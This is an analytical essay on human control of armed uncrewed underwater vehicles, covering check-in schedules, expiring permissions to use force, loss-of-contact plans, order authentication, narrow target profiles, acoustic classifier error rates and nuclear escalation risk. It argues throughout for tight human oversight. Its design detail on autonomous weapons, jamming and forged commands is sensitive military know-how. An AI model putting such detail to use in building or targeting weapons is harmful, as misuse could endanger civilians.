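The vehicle must also wait at the surface long enough for operators to make a decision. The planner can time operators in rehearsals and base the wait on the slower results. Unlike the Rutgers glider, which dives again if no orders arrive, a patrol vehicle should treat an unanswered report as a missed check-in. If waiting that long at the surface is too dangerous, the vehicle can lock its weapons, hold at a safe depth nearby and come back for the answer.

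### Human in, on or out of the loop

Discussions of autonomy usually classify human control by the operator's relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, apply this classification to UUVs launched from a future attack submarine. An operator in the loop continuously supervises or controls one vehicle, and they assume that attacks will continue to require this. An operator on the loop oversees several vehicles that signal when they need direction, for example during a coordinated search. When the operator is out of the loop, the vehicles need no input but still accept commands. Landreth and Pfau limit this last arrangement to tasks that use no force.

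In a model of a submarine with eight UUVs and four crews, one operator could handle one vehicle in the loop, three on the loop or 18 out of it. Raising the ratio from one vehicle per operator to three increased the distance scanned in a day from 240 to 659 miles. Raising it from three to 18 added no distance, but two crews could then do the work of four. Most of the benefit therefore came with a human still on the loop. The ratios were assumed, so the results do not show that one person can safely supervise that many vehicles.

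Landreth and Pfau expect longer-range contact to consist of occasional status updates. The vehicle would therefore have to stay close to the submarine, or come up and remain in contact, to keep a human in the loop for an attack.

When writing limits, it is more useful to ask what happens if the operator does not answer. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reproduces a scale from an American combat-drone programme that distinguishes management by consent, where the system recommends an action and waits for the operator to decide, from management by exception, where it acts by itself unless the operator cancels within a set time. If the link fails, a vehicle that needs consent stops, while one managed by exception goes ahead. Continuing a patrol should need consent, because otherwise a broken transmitter counts as approval. Management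 by exception is fine for actions that reduce risk, such as turning away from a ship.

### Automation bias and workload

People tend to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 flight simulation experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored the system less well than people who had only the instruments. The consequences can be fatal, as in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

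UUV operators have more time, but after a hundred uneventful reports they may press "continue" out of habit. The screen should not preselect that answer. It can also withhold the software's recommendation until the operator has assessed the traffic and the vehicle's position. During exercises, supervisors can plant errors in some reports, such as a position that the vehicle could not have reached. The share of these errors that operators catch is better evidence of how carefully they review reports than a log of completed check-ins.

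Supervising more vehicles makes careful checking harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. After small reductions, people still reported a higher workload than the smaller group would normally cause. The task was much simpler than judging a patrol report. The researchers also warn against a universal limit on vehicles per operator, because the right limit depends on the task and the interface.

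If each vehicle needs a decision every three hours and each decision takes 10 minutes, one operator can handle at most 18 vehicles, with no time for breaks or faults. When the link returns after an outage, all 18 may need decisions at once, and the last would wait almost three hours for an answer. Staggered check-ins and a second operator on call would help, as would a rule that vehicles with locked weapons and no faults are answered last.

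### How long each permission should last

A Department of Defense guide recommends that a human's approval to attack a target expire after a time that suits the mission. Like the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the guide also says that a weapon should not select new targets by itself when communications fail.

Permissions to move, sense and use force need separate expiry times. If they all lapsed together, a vehicle that missed one check-in would have to stop in the water with its collision sensors off. The example below uses the shortened surfacing routine from the previous section, in which the vehicle surfaces about every hour and goes at most three hours without contact if one check-in fails.

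| Permission | Example expiry | What determines it | What happens when it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on patrol | 3 hours | Acceptable silence, navigation margin, battery | The patrol ends, but the vehicle may still avoid collisions and go to safety |
| Sensing for the mission | 3 hours, or sooner if a state's consent ends | Legal consent, sensitivity of the data | Recording stops, but navigation and collision sensors stay on |
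| Using force | 30 minutes or one launch, whichever comes first | How soon another vessel could arrive | The weapons lock |

To decide how long permission to use force should last, the planner can start with the time another ship would need to reach the attack area. If the nearest civilian ship is 20 km away and can make 15 knots (7.7 m/s), it could arrive in 43 minutes. If permission expires after 30 minutes, an attack begun at the last moment has 13 minutes to finish before the ship could arrive. A 30-knot ferry could cover the same distance in under 22 minutes, so 30 minutes would be too long. The operator may also be unaware of small boats, and the military reasons for the attack may change sooner than the traffic does. The calculation therefore gives a maximum, and the right limit may be much lower.

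With these settings, the weapons would stay locked for about half the patrol or more, even if every contact succeeded. A navy that finds this unacceptable has to shorten the time between check-ins or justify making each permission last longer.

The countdown should start when the human decides, not when the message arrives. With a 30-minute limit, an order that spends 20 minutes in a queue would reach the vehicle with 10 minutes left. The vehicle should measure the time with an onboard clock that a GPS signal cannot set back.

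### The loss-of-contact plan

The Department of Defense recommends that uncrewed systems distinguish planned silence, such as a dive, from an unexpected loss of communications. A UUV starts its loss-of-contact plan when a scheduled check-in fails, including when the link works but nobody answers. Collision avoidance stays on throughout.

1. **Lock the weapons.** The planner chooses whether they can unlock when the link returns. They should not do so without a new order. The vehicle should also discard any attack order it received before the silence.
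2. **Retry.** The vehicle can stay at the surface or dive and try somewhere else. Staying makes sense if waves are washing over the aerial or the satellite is busy. Near heavy traffic or a hostile patrol, it should leave after a few minutes. If it has a second type of link, it should try that too.
3. **Go to a meeting point.** A nearby point is quicker to reach, but whatever blocked the first contact may also affect it. The planner should provide several points, and the vehicle should rule out any that its battery cannot reach.
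4. **Wait or return.** The vehicle can wait until its battery falls to the level needed for the trip home plus a reserve. The Department of Defense lists a system that "returns armed" among the dangers of a lost link, so an armed UUV should go to an isolated recovery point and not into a harbour.
5. **Surface or settle on the seabed.** The vehicle needs a final state in which it can remain until someone collects it.

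A vehicle is easiest to find at the surface, both for friendly forces and for anyone else. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* describes how Iran twice seized US Navy Saildrones, which are uncrewed surface vessels, in 2022. An Iranian support ship towed one away, and days later a frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Iran returned them under American pressure. A floating UUV also drifts and may lie in the path of ships.

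Settling on the seabed hides the vehicle and keeps it clear of ships' hulls. It works only where the water is shallower than the vehicle's depth limit, and the vehicle may sink into mud or snag a trawl. Operators can no longer reach it by satellite, and once its battery dies it may never come up. If it carries a torpedo, other states could reasonably take the unattended vehicle for a mine. Surfacing is usually the better default. Settling is defensible if a recovery team knows the vehicle's exact location, can reach it before the battery runs out, and can find it with an acoustic beacon. If a planner can accept neither surfacing nor settling for an armed vehicle, the patrol should not go ahead.

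The final state must also suit the fault. The Department of Defense describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel.

A vehicle can lose its operators while still working normally. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises this problem for navies that control such systems from a ship. Under the Department of Defense's handover procedure, the old operator keeps control until the new one confirms receiving all the necessary data. Operators on a sunken ship cannot complete that procedure. The patrol order should therefore name a successor before launch, and the vehicle should accept that successor's orders only after contact with the original operator has failed.

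### Seaglider's recovery state

Seaglider, an unarmed ocean glider that scientists have used for years, offers a comparison. The *Parameter Reference Manual* (2021) from the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory describes two main states. In the diving state, the glider dives repeatedly. In the recovery state, it stays at the surface, waits for instructions and reports its position at intervals, about every 10 minutes with the manual's example setting.

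Many faults trigger recovery, including a low battery, excessive depth, repeated motor errors and a dive that lasts too long. A pilot can also order it. The glider then stays in recovery until a "resume" command lets it dive again. Neither the ordinary "go" command nor a restart of the glider's computer releases it. A patrol vehicle should have the same protection, or a software crash could cancel a safety hold.

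An old command can send the glider out of recovery without a new human decision. The glider collects its commands from a file on a shore computer each time it calls. While it is diving, "resume" has the same effect as "go", so a pilot who leaves "resume" in the file may not notice the mistake. If a fault later sends the glider into recovery, it will read the old command at its next call and dive again. A patrol vehicle can avoid this if every release order has its own number and works only once.

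Missed calls do not put Seaglider into recovery by default. After a set number of dives without a successful call, the glider only increases its buoyancy at the surface to lift the aerial higher, and then continues diving, much as MBARI's vehicles do. The pilot can choose other responses:

- enter recovery;
- head for a preset escape position;
- try to hold its present position;
- spend longer at the surface between dives so that others can find it.

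The manual's example setting includes recovery and a text message reporting the glider's position. APL-UW can leave the choice to the pilot because the usual harm from a bad choice is a lost glider. For an armed vehicle, locking the weapons after a missed check-in should be mandatory.

### Could an enemy disable the fleet by jamming?

Opponents argue that expiring permissions give an enemy an easy defence. A jammer near a surfacing point can block GPS and satellite signals, and interference with the satellite could affect many vehicles. If every vehicle needs a human to renew its permission to attack, blocking check-ins for half an hour could disarm the whole fleet.

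Jamming would stop the vehicles from attacking, but they would not be lost. They could still avoid ships, travel to a meeting point outside the jammed area and come home. If their orders allowed it, they could keep recording for a while after the weapons locked. A jammer also reveals its position when it transmits. An enemy would therefore gain little by jamming a patrol that watches cables.

The reply is weaker for a vehicle whose main purpose is to stop a warship, because an intact UUV with locked weapons will not stop one. A commander might then want permission to last longer during jamming. But the vehicle often cannot tell jamming from a storm or a broken aerial. Suppose ten vehicles each attempt seven contacts a day and one attempt in 20 fails for ordinary reasons. The fleet would then have three or four failures a day with no enemy involved, and each would extend an armed vehicle's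 authority when nobody could correct it. If a commander considers a longer permission justified, a human should set it before the dive, for a smaller area, and a failed contact should never extend it.

An enemy who learns the loss-of-contact plan could also use jamming to steer vehicles, by blocking their check-ins and waiting at the meeting point. Planners should vary meeting points between patrols and avoid sending the whole fleet to the same one.

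### Forged orders

A forged order can do more damage than jamming because it can make the vehicle act. One danger the Department of Defense lists is that someone could take over an uncrewed surface vessel and steer it into its host ship. The department recommends that a system accept valid commands from only one authorised controller at a time, and reject and report all others.

To prove that an order is genuine, the sender can attach a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. A typical 128-bit code takes 1.3 seconds to send at 100 bit/s, so even a slow acoustic modem can carry it. An enemy could still record a genuine order and play it back later, so each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time. The vehicle must refuse any order that has expired or repeats a number it has already accepted.

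Anyone who captures a vehicle may also find its keys. Digital signatures limit the damage because the operators keep the private key that signs orders, and the vehicle carries only the public key that checks them. A captured vehicle therefore doesn't help anyone forge orders to the others. A common type of signature is 512 bits long and takes about five seconds to send at 100 bit/s. APL-UW offers a related option for Seaglider to accept signed text messages as command files.

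An order to fire needs more protection than other orders. The Department of Defense recommends at least two separate messages, one to arm and one to fire, each resulting from a distinct action by the controller. Each message should carry the weapon's or vehicle's identifier, and the vehicle should act only if the messages arrive in the right order. This guards against accidental and forged commands, but not against an operator who has misjudged the target.

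A vehicle that receives an invalid order should ignore it, keep to its existing limits and report the attempt at the next check-in. If every invalid message made the vehicle surface, an enemy could bring it up by transmitting nonsense. Orders that sound safe, such as to surface or return, also need authentication because a forged one can deliver the vehicle to an enemy.

A false GPS signal can mislead a vehicle even when no one has sent it an order. After each surfacing, the software should compare the new GPS fix with its dead-reckoning estimate. If the two differ by more than the navigation margin allows, the vehicle should keep its weapons locked and report both positions. The operator should find out which position is wrong before renewing any permission.

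## Narrowing what the vehicle may treat as a target

An armed vehicle can obey a genuine, up-to-date order and still hit the wrong vessel. How likely that is depends largely on how much of the choice of target the order leaves to software. A planner can pick from four levels of permission, listed here from strictest to loosest:

| Permission | Communication it needs | What the sensors must do |
|---|---|---|
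| Report only, with no weapon aboard | A contact soon enough for the report to be useful | Detect vessels and record the evidence |
| Launch only on a human order, at one identified target | A two-way link at the moment of decision, able to carry the evidence | Keep track of the target until the order arrives |
| Attack a target that a human chose before the vehicle lost contact | A two-way link when the human chooses, none afterwards | Follow that vessel, or recognise it again |
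| Attack anything that matches a target profile | None once the permission starts | Tell lawful targets from everything else that may pass |

An unarmed vehicle can still contribute to an attack, because its report can bring a crewed ship or aircraft. The crew will look again, so a wrong report usually results in a wasted trip. When a human orders a launch, the order should name one vessel and lapse as soon as the vehicle loses track of it.

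Letting the vehicle attack only a target that a human chose earlier is less strict than it looks, because the vehicle may lose that target and have to recognise it again by sound. At 1.5 m/s, a UUV falls 22 km behind a 15-knot ship in an hour. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of recognition on 50 known ships, using recordings from voyages at least six hours apart. The model ranked the right ship first about 53% of the time and in its top five about 69% of the time. Every test clip came from one of the 50 ships, so the test did not measure whether the model could reject an unfamiliar ship.

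Permission to attack a chosen target should end if the vehicle loses track of it, even briefly. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) accepts that locking on to a predefined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. But a vehicle that loses its target and later attacks a similar vessel has selected that vessel by matching a profile, even if its order named a single ship.

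The ICRC stresses that if the order allows attack by target profile, the commander has to judge every possible strike in advance. The commander can realistically do this only if the profile is narrow.

### Mines and torpedoes as precedents

Navies have long used weapons, such as influence mines, that attack whatever fits a profile. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and notes that armed forces have used them far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences. Most other autonomous weapons attack only military objects, such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Almost all of them have a human supervisor who can step in, but a submerged UUV does not.

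*When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) describes an autonomous torpedo as a "swimming" mine. It observes that CAPTOR, the American mine that released a homing torpedo, and similar systems had caused no civilian casualties. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there is no public indication that CAPTOR was ever used in combat. A mine also stays in one place, where its owners can study the traffic beforehand, while a patrolling UUV meets different traffic as it moves.

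Homing torpedoes are a more useful precedent. A torpedo selects its target only within a small volume of water and for a matter of minutes. The crew can choose where the seeker switches on and how far the torpedo runs. Some anti-submarine torpedoes also have a depth ceiling that keeps them below the hulls of surface ships. The ceiling protects hospital ships and trawlers without the torpedo having to recognise them. Planners should use such simple physical limits wherever possible, and rely on classification only where those limits are not enough.

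### Writing the profile

A profile can combine several limits, each of which excludes vessels that the others would let through. For a wartime patrol against submarines, it might look like this:

| Limit | Example | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Class of vessel | Submarines only | Whose submarine it is |
| Place | One block of deep water, closed to other traffic | Neutral submarines whose navies do not report their plans |
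| Time | 30 minutes from a human's decision | Anything that changes within the 30 minutes |
| Behavior | Submerged below 50 m | A damaged submarine that cannot surface |
| Number of attacks | One launch, after which the weapons lock | Whether that launch is at the right vessel |

The class of permitted targets should include only objects that are military by nature, because a merchant ship's legal status can change without any change in its sound.

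Sparrow and Lucas consider a very strict limit based on behavior, which would allow attacks only on vessels that are firing weapons. This would protect most neutral warships, but they acknowledge that it would also make the vehicle much less useful for closing an area to an enemy or for striking first. Under looser limits, a ship's behavior is easier to misread. For example, a ship that moves slowly and changes course often may be hunting a submarine, fishing or searching for survivors.

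The profile also needs a list of protected vessels, including hospital ships, rescue craft, passenger ships and neutral vessels. Any evidence that a vessel belongs on this list should override a match with the target class, and the vehicle should treat an unknown vessel as protected.

Many research classifiers are closed-set, meaning they must assign every sound to one of the classes they were trained on. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses one for underwater communication signals. If a closed-set ship classifier processes the sound of a vessel type that was not in its training data, it still assigns the nearest label, which could be "warship". An armed vehicle needs a classifier with a "none of these" output, and the vehicle must hold fire when it gets that output.

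### What sound cannot settle

A hydrophone can pick up machinery and propeller noise, which is sometimes enough to identify a class of vessel. But whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that have no effect on the sound.

Identifying a submarine's class doesn't always establish its nationality. Russia, China, India, Iran, Vietnam and Algeria all operate Kilo-class submarines, for example. Sparrow and Lucas note that recognising a neutral warship may require knowledge of its past movements and of how it is behaving towards others, and a vehicle that has heard the warship for only ten minutes has little information about either.

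Hospital ships are also hard to identify by sound. The American hospital ships Mercy and Comfort are converted oil tankers, and a hydrophone cannot detect their white paint or red crosses. According to PHAP's *Updating the ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention*, the ICRC's updated commentary states that traditional markings may no longer be enough now that weapons strike from long distances. In 1986, the ICRC told a Red Cross conference that the protection of medical ships largely depended on the technical means of identifying them, according to *Underwater acoustic identification of hospital ships* (1988).

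A treaty text in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, provides for an underwater signal. The ship transmits the letters YYY in Morse code, followed by its call sign, on a frequency such as 5 kHz. An armed UUV should listen for this signal and hold fire if it detects it. Failure to detect the signal doesn't show that a ship may be attacked, because the signal is optional and other noise can drown it out.

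Ships surrender with flags, lights and radio messages, which a submerged vehicle cannot reliably detect. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a surrender beacon that autonomous weapons could detect. But a disabled ship may be unable to signal at all, and if its engines have stopped, it may sound much like a ship lying in wait.

Sparrow and Lucas argue that the ethics of a UUV attacking a ship that has surrendered depend on whether the UUV is a weapon or a vessel. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, sinking it is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas a vessel that fires on a ship that has clearly surrendered commits a war crime. They doubt that treating the UUV as a weapon is still a good defence if days rather than hours pass between its deployment and the attack. This is another reason to limit how long the UUV has permission to use force.

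These difficulties are smallest for submerged targets because, as Sparrow and Lucas note, few civilian submarines resemble military ones in size or sound. But civilian submersibles work mainly around oil rigs and undersea cables, which some patrols guard.

### The false-alarm calculation

A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the times it reports a target. Suppose a vehicle hears 200 vessels on a patrol and one is a lawful target. The classifier detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other vessels. The share of its alarms that are right is

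$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 199} \approx 32\%.$$

On average, each patrol produces about two false alarms and slightly less than one correct alarm. If closing the area to other traffic cuts the number of vessels to 20, including the target, the same classifier produces an average of 0.19 false alarms per patrol, and about 83% of its alarms are correct.

A limit of one launch reduces the damage but does not make the launch accurate. If the vehicle fires at the first vessel it flags, and the target is equally likely to arrive at any point in the sequence, the results are:

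| | 200 vessels | 20 vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 83% |
| Chance of firing at the target | 41% | 86% |
| Chance of firing at a wrong vessel | 58% | 9% |
| Chance of not firing | 1% | 4% |

The benefit of closing an area depends on which vessels leave. Large ships receive navigation warnings and usually heed them, so those that remain may be small boats and other vessels that the classifier classifies poorly. The enemy may stay away too. If no lawful target enters the area, every alarm is false, however good the classifier is. The planner therefore needs evidence that a target is likely to come, as well as evidence that other vessels are not.

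Requiring a second sensor test to agree with the first improves these odds, but how much depends on how often both tests make the same errors. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the expected number of false alarms among 200 vessels falls from 1.99 to 0.02, and about 98% of alarms are correct. If half the vessels that cause a false alarm on the first test also cause one on the second, about one false alarm remains and just under half of all alarms are correct.

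Two programs that analyse the same hydrophone recording are likely to make the same mistakes, because a distorted echo or unusual engine can cause errors in both. A depth measurement or a report from another sensor gives more independent evidence. Listening for longer may not help. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a ship's details whether their sound classifier would be right. Guessing "right" every time was correct for 61.7% of clips, but a model given the ship's identity and draught reached 76.8%. Some ships are evidently consistently hard to classify, so ten agreeing results from one ship are much weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

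### How acoustic classifiers perform under changed conditions

The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is an assumption, and public research gives little reason to expect that rate on patrol. Most experiments sort ordinary ships into a few types, and the results often get worse when the ships, location or distance change.

Hashemi and colleagues assembled 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 ships that passed hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia in western Canada. They trained classifiers to sort five-second clips into cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and background noise. They tested the classifiers once with clips from the same ship allowed in both training and testing, and once using only ships absent from the training data. They made the same comparison on VTUAD, an older collection from the same strait.

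Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, trained four models on Canadian recordings and tested them on 30 Spanish recordings of passenger vessels. Three of the models were standard image-recognition networks, and the fourth started from a model trained on 300,000 hours of human speech.

In *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks*, Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025) used the VTUAD recordings to study how distance affects ship classification. An earlier model did well when all the ships were within one range of distances, but worse when the distances were mixed. Their model, CATFISH, learns which frequencies to emphasise and can use measurements of the water.

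| Test | Accuracy in familiar conditions | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| New ships (Hashemi and colleagues) | 82.6% | 66.5% |
| New ships, VTUAD recordings (Hashemi and colleagues) | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| New location, standard networks (Huang and colleagues) | 92–96% | 53–70% |
| New location, speech-based model (Huang and colleagues) | 99% | 80% on 5-second clips, 97% on full recordings |
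| Mixed distances, earlier model (Elsborg and colleagues) | 93–95% | 84% |
| Mixed distances, CATFISH (Elsborg and colleagues) | 95–98% | 96.6% |

The speech-based model and CATFISH show real progress, but we cannot tell from either result how such a system would perform on patrol. All the Spanish test recordings were of passenger vessels, so a model that applied the "passenger" label too readily would also score well, and the test could not measure how often the model mistook other ships for passenger vessels. Two of the three standard networks did slightly worse on full recordings than on short clips, which again suggests that more sound from the same ship does not always correct an error. CATFISH handled mixed distances well, but it was tested on a collection where Hashemi and colleagues found that familiar ships greatly inflate the scores.

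More training data improves accuracy, but only slightly. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in training raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by only about one. Cao and colleagues added their own recordings to the training set, which raised their model's accuracy on four ship types from 68.1% to 69.4%, again with ships that were new to the model.

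The vessels that matter most to an armed patrol are scarce in the public data. Cao and colleagues labelled about 1.1 million ten-second clips by vessel type, using the ships' own radio broadcasts. Only 3,834 clips came from military vessels, 120 (20 minutes of sound) from medical vessels, and 18 from ships labelled as noncombatant. A warship that turns off its transmitter does not appear in such a collection. Hashemi and colleagues left out clips with two or more ships nearby, although a real target may be sailing with others.

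These accuracy figures do not directly give a false-alarm rate for submarines, and navies may be able to train much better classifiers on their secret recordings. But a modest increase in the error rate would make alarms much less reliable. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of other vessels, only 9% of its alarms would be correct among 200 vessels, and half among 20.

The ICRC wants unpredictable weapons banned and is especially concerned about machine-learning systems that change after an attack has begun. At a minimum, an armed vehicle's classifier should not keep learning during a patrol.

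### The military case for attack without a link

The best military argument for letting a vehicle attack by profile is that asking a human first may take too long. Suppose the vehicle can hear a submarine up to 5 km away in any direction. A submarine moving at 10 knots (5.1 m/s) crosses the full 10 km width of that area in 32 minutes. If the vehicle takes 5 minutes to surface from 100 m, 3 to get a fix, 10 to contact a human and 10 to receive a decision, it has about four minutes left. By then it may no longer hear the target. Sparrow and Lucas add that a submersible loses much of its stealth when it asks a human for approval.

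Turner (2021), a Canadian naval officer, goes further in the student paper *Uncrewed Subsurface Vessels*, arguing that programmers can build the legal rules into the vehicle, which will then apply them without fear, anger or pressure from superiors. Navies already let computers control warships' missile defences because people react too slowly. An uncrewed vehicle can also hold fire even if it will be destroyed, for example when a ship with civilians aboard shoots at it.

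Human control does not guarantee restraint. A 1936 treaty bound submarines to the same rules as surface ships, but the ICRC recounts that torpedo attacks on neutral, merchant and hospital ships were common in the Second World War. Crews could see some of those ships through a periscope.

Turner makes a strong case that a vehicle would obey its rules, but gives little evidence that it could apply them correctly. A programmer can write "do not attack neutral submarines", but the rule works only if the vehicle can find out which submarines are neutral. The comparison with missile defence does not fit well either, because a missile flying towards a warship is hardly ever civilian and the ship's crew can switch the defence system off.

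An uncrewed vehicle can also take precautions that would endanger a crew. Sparrow and Lucas point out that it could release a buoy, use active sonar or surface to identify a target, so the law may expect more precautions from it than from a crewed submarine. They also acknowledge the objection that losing the vehicle could endanger friendly forces that depend on it. This objection has some merit when the vehicle is protecting a convoy, but much less when it is watching a cable.

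As a compromise, the vehicle could refer a decision to a human only when its classification is uncertain. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that this would work, because judging the risk of a mistake may be as hard as identifying the target. If the classifier labels a hospital ship as a tanker with high confidence, the vehicle will not refer the decision to a human.

The military case is therefore strongest when war has been declared, the water is deep and closed to other traffic, the targets are submerged, there is good reason to expect an enemy, and the vehicle has permission for only one launch. In other circumstances, a UUV can report what it hears and leave the attack to a force that can check the target again. Some targets will escape, and a commander who finds that unacceptable should have to show why no crewed ship, aircraft or better-connected vehicle could cover the same water.

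### Submarines that carry nuclear weapons

Even a lawful attack on an enemy submarine could have far worse consequences than the loss of the submarine. Several nuclear powers keep part of their arsenal on submarines so that it would survive a surprise attack. If one of these submarines disappears during a conventional war, its government may suspect that an enemy is destroying its ability to retaliate, and may feel pressure to use its remaining weapons before losing them. Political scientist Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* examines this danger.

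A target profile that permits attacks on submarines might not exclude those that carry nuclear missiles. Missile submarines are usually larger than attack submarines, but size is hard to judge from a faint sound, and attack submarines often escort them. Some attack submarines can carry nuclear weapons too. In October 1962, American crews dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some of those aboard, the captain considered firing it.

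Turner suggests placing armed UUVs at the mouth of Kola Bay, where they could do irreparable damage to Russia's Northern Fleet. The paper does not discuss the problem that this fleet includes many of Russia's nuclear-missile submarines. Even if the vehicles were limited to attacking surface warships, Russia could not verify this and might see their presence near its bases as preparation for a first strike.

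Some strategists have considered such a threat useful. The US Navy's Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, envisaged attacks on Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, partly to put pressure on Moscow to end it. That was a choice for political leaders, who could weigh the danger and call off the attacks. A UUV that attacks anything that matches a target profile could start the same crisis by mistake, before anyone could intervene.

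A planner should exclude the bases, approach routes and likely patrol areas of nuclear-armed submarines. Secrecy makes the patrol areas uncertain, so the excluded areas have to be large. Where an armed UUV could still meet such a submarine, it should attack submerged targets only on a human order. The officer who gives that order needs authority from political leaders to accept the nuclear risk.

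## Building the limits into the vehicle and testing them

A UUV needs a safety layer to enforce a depth limit or a time limit on a permission. This layer is simple software or hardware that measures the depth or the time and can overrule everything else on board, including the mission software, when the vehicle reaches a limit.

### Why the limits need their own software

Mission software plans routes, interprets sonar and chooses the next task. It is large and changes often. If it also enforces the depth limit, any update could break that limit, and a crash would disable both the planner and the limit. A separate layer with a few dozen rules can stay the same while the mission software changes, and a reviewer can read all of it.

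Keeping the safety layer separate from the mission software matters most when that software is learned, for example a neural network trained in simulation to choose headings and depths. Engineers cannot find a depth limit by inspecting the network's parameters. The network may keep the vehicle shallow in every test, but engineers cannot list the sensor readings that would make it dive too far, and retraining can change its behavior in ways they did not intend. With a separate safety layer, they can show that the vehicle will not dive to 300 m without having to prove that the network never commands that depth. The 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes this arrangement, in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over from a complex one when the system approaches its safe bounds.

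The safety layer must take over early enough for the vehicle to level out before it passes its maximum safe depth. A vehicle that descends at 0.5 m/s and needs 20 seconds to level out could sink up to 10 m further, so the layer must act at least 10 m above that depth.

Many AUVs divide the work between two computers. The main computer reads the sensors and drives the propeller and fins. The mission computer, also known as the payload or "backseat" computer, sends it a desired heading, speed and depth. The safety layer belongs on the main computer, between those requests and the motors. It can enforce some limits much better than others:

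| Limit | What the layer measures | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Water pressure | A blocked or drifting sensor |
| Time | An onboard clock | A reset or a clock fault |
| Battery reserve | Voltage | An old or cold battery that fails suddenly |
| Operating zone | Estimated position | Any navigation error |
| Target profile | The classifier's output | Any classifier error |

No simple rule can detect when a classifier has mistaken a trawler for a warship, but the safety layer can still keep the weapons locked except at permitted depths and times, and lock them again after one launch.

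### How Morpheus lends control to its mission software

Randeni, Sacarny and colleagues (2022), in *Morpheus*, describe a working example in unusual detail. Morpheus is a research AUV from MIT, 0.9 m long and 12 cm across, with fins that fold out for tight turns. Its safety manager works in five steps:

1. Before launch, the operators set a maximum depth, a minimum battery voltage, and maximum values for motor current and air pressure inside the hull. They also set a start delay and a mission duration.
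2. After the delay, the motor software opens an electrical gate that otherwise keeps the propeller off.
3. The safety manager lends control to the mission software for the set duration.
4. If a measurement breaks a rule, the manager switches the vehicle to a safe mode that suits that rule.
5. When the duration ends, the manager starts the mission-ending mode, whatever the mission software is doing.

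A high motor current can mean that something has jammed the propeller. The pressure rule detects leaks. The team pumps some air out of the hull before launch, so a rise in pressure shows that the hull is not watertight.

The fixed loan of control is a time-limited permission built into the vehicle, and it expires even if the mission software has frozen. On Morpheus, it lasts the whole mission. A patrol vehicle could instead lend control for three hours, with the loan continuing only if a human renews it at a check-in.

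Several of Morpheus's design choices suit a small research vehicle better than a patrol vehicle. To save space, Morpheus ran its payload autonomy on the same small computer as the safety manager, so a power fault or a frozen operating system could stop both. That computer also opens the propeller gate, so the gate gives little protection if the computer fails. A patrol vehicle needs a gate that closes by itself unless a working program keeps refreshing the signal that holds it open.

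Operators can also turn off the safety settings, which gives the mission software unconditional control. This is useful for testing on a workbench, but on a patrol vehicle it should require a physical key or plug that nobody can operate remotely. The check-in report should show whether the safety settings are on or off.

The connection between the two sets of software is a less obvious weakness. Randeni and colleagues let a payload publish any variable to the main software. This makes it easy to add new instruments, but a faulty payload could, in principle, overwrite a depth reading that the safety manager relies on. A stricter connection would accept only a heading, a speed and a depth from the mission computer.

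The safety manager's listed rules do not include position because Morpheus relies on the autonomy software for no-go areas. OpRegionV24 has the same weakness, since it runs as a module of the mission software and stops checking its polygons if that software freezes. The main computer should therefore check the outer boundary independently.

The team ran its vehicles for hundreds of hours in the Charles River over two years, mainly to measure how well they manoeuvred. These runs show that the software is reliable enough for research. Testers have to breach the limits deliberately to show that the safety manager catches every breach.

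### Ranking safety above the mission

A safety manager with many rules also needs an order of priority. Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, arrange an AUV's decisions as a behavior tree, a method from computer games. The software works through a branching list of checks and actions from the top, and repeats this at a fixed rate. Each pass is a tick. In their design, a tick asks these questions in order:

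1. Is the vehicle safe? If not, abort or avoid the obstacle.
2. Has the operator given clearance? If not, prepare the vehicle and wait.
3. Is the mission plan up to date? If not, update it.
4. Is the mission complete? If not, continue it. If so, surface and switch off the instruments.

The control software ends each tick (one pass through its checks and tasks) at the first problem it detects, so the vehicle cannot carry on surveying while a safety check fails. If the vehicle leaks, goes too deep, has a stuck propeller or fin, or cannot climb or descend, it drops a weight and surfaces.

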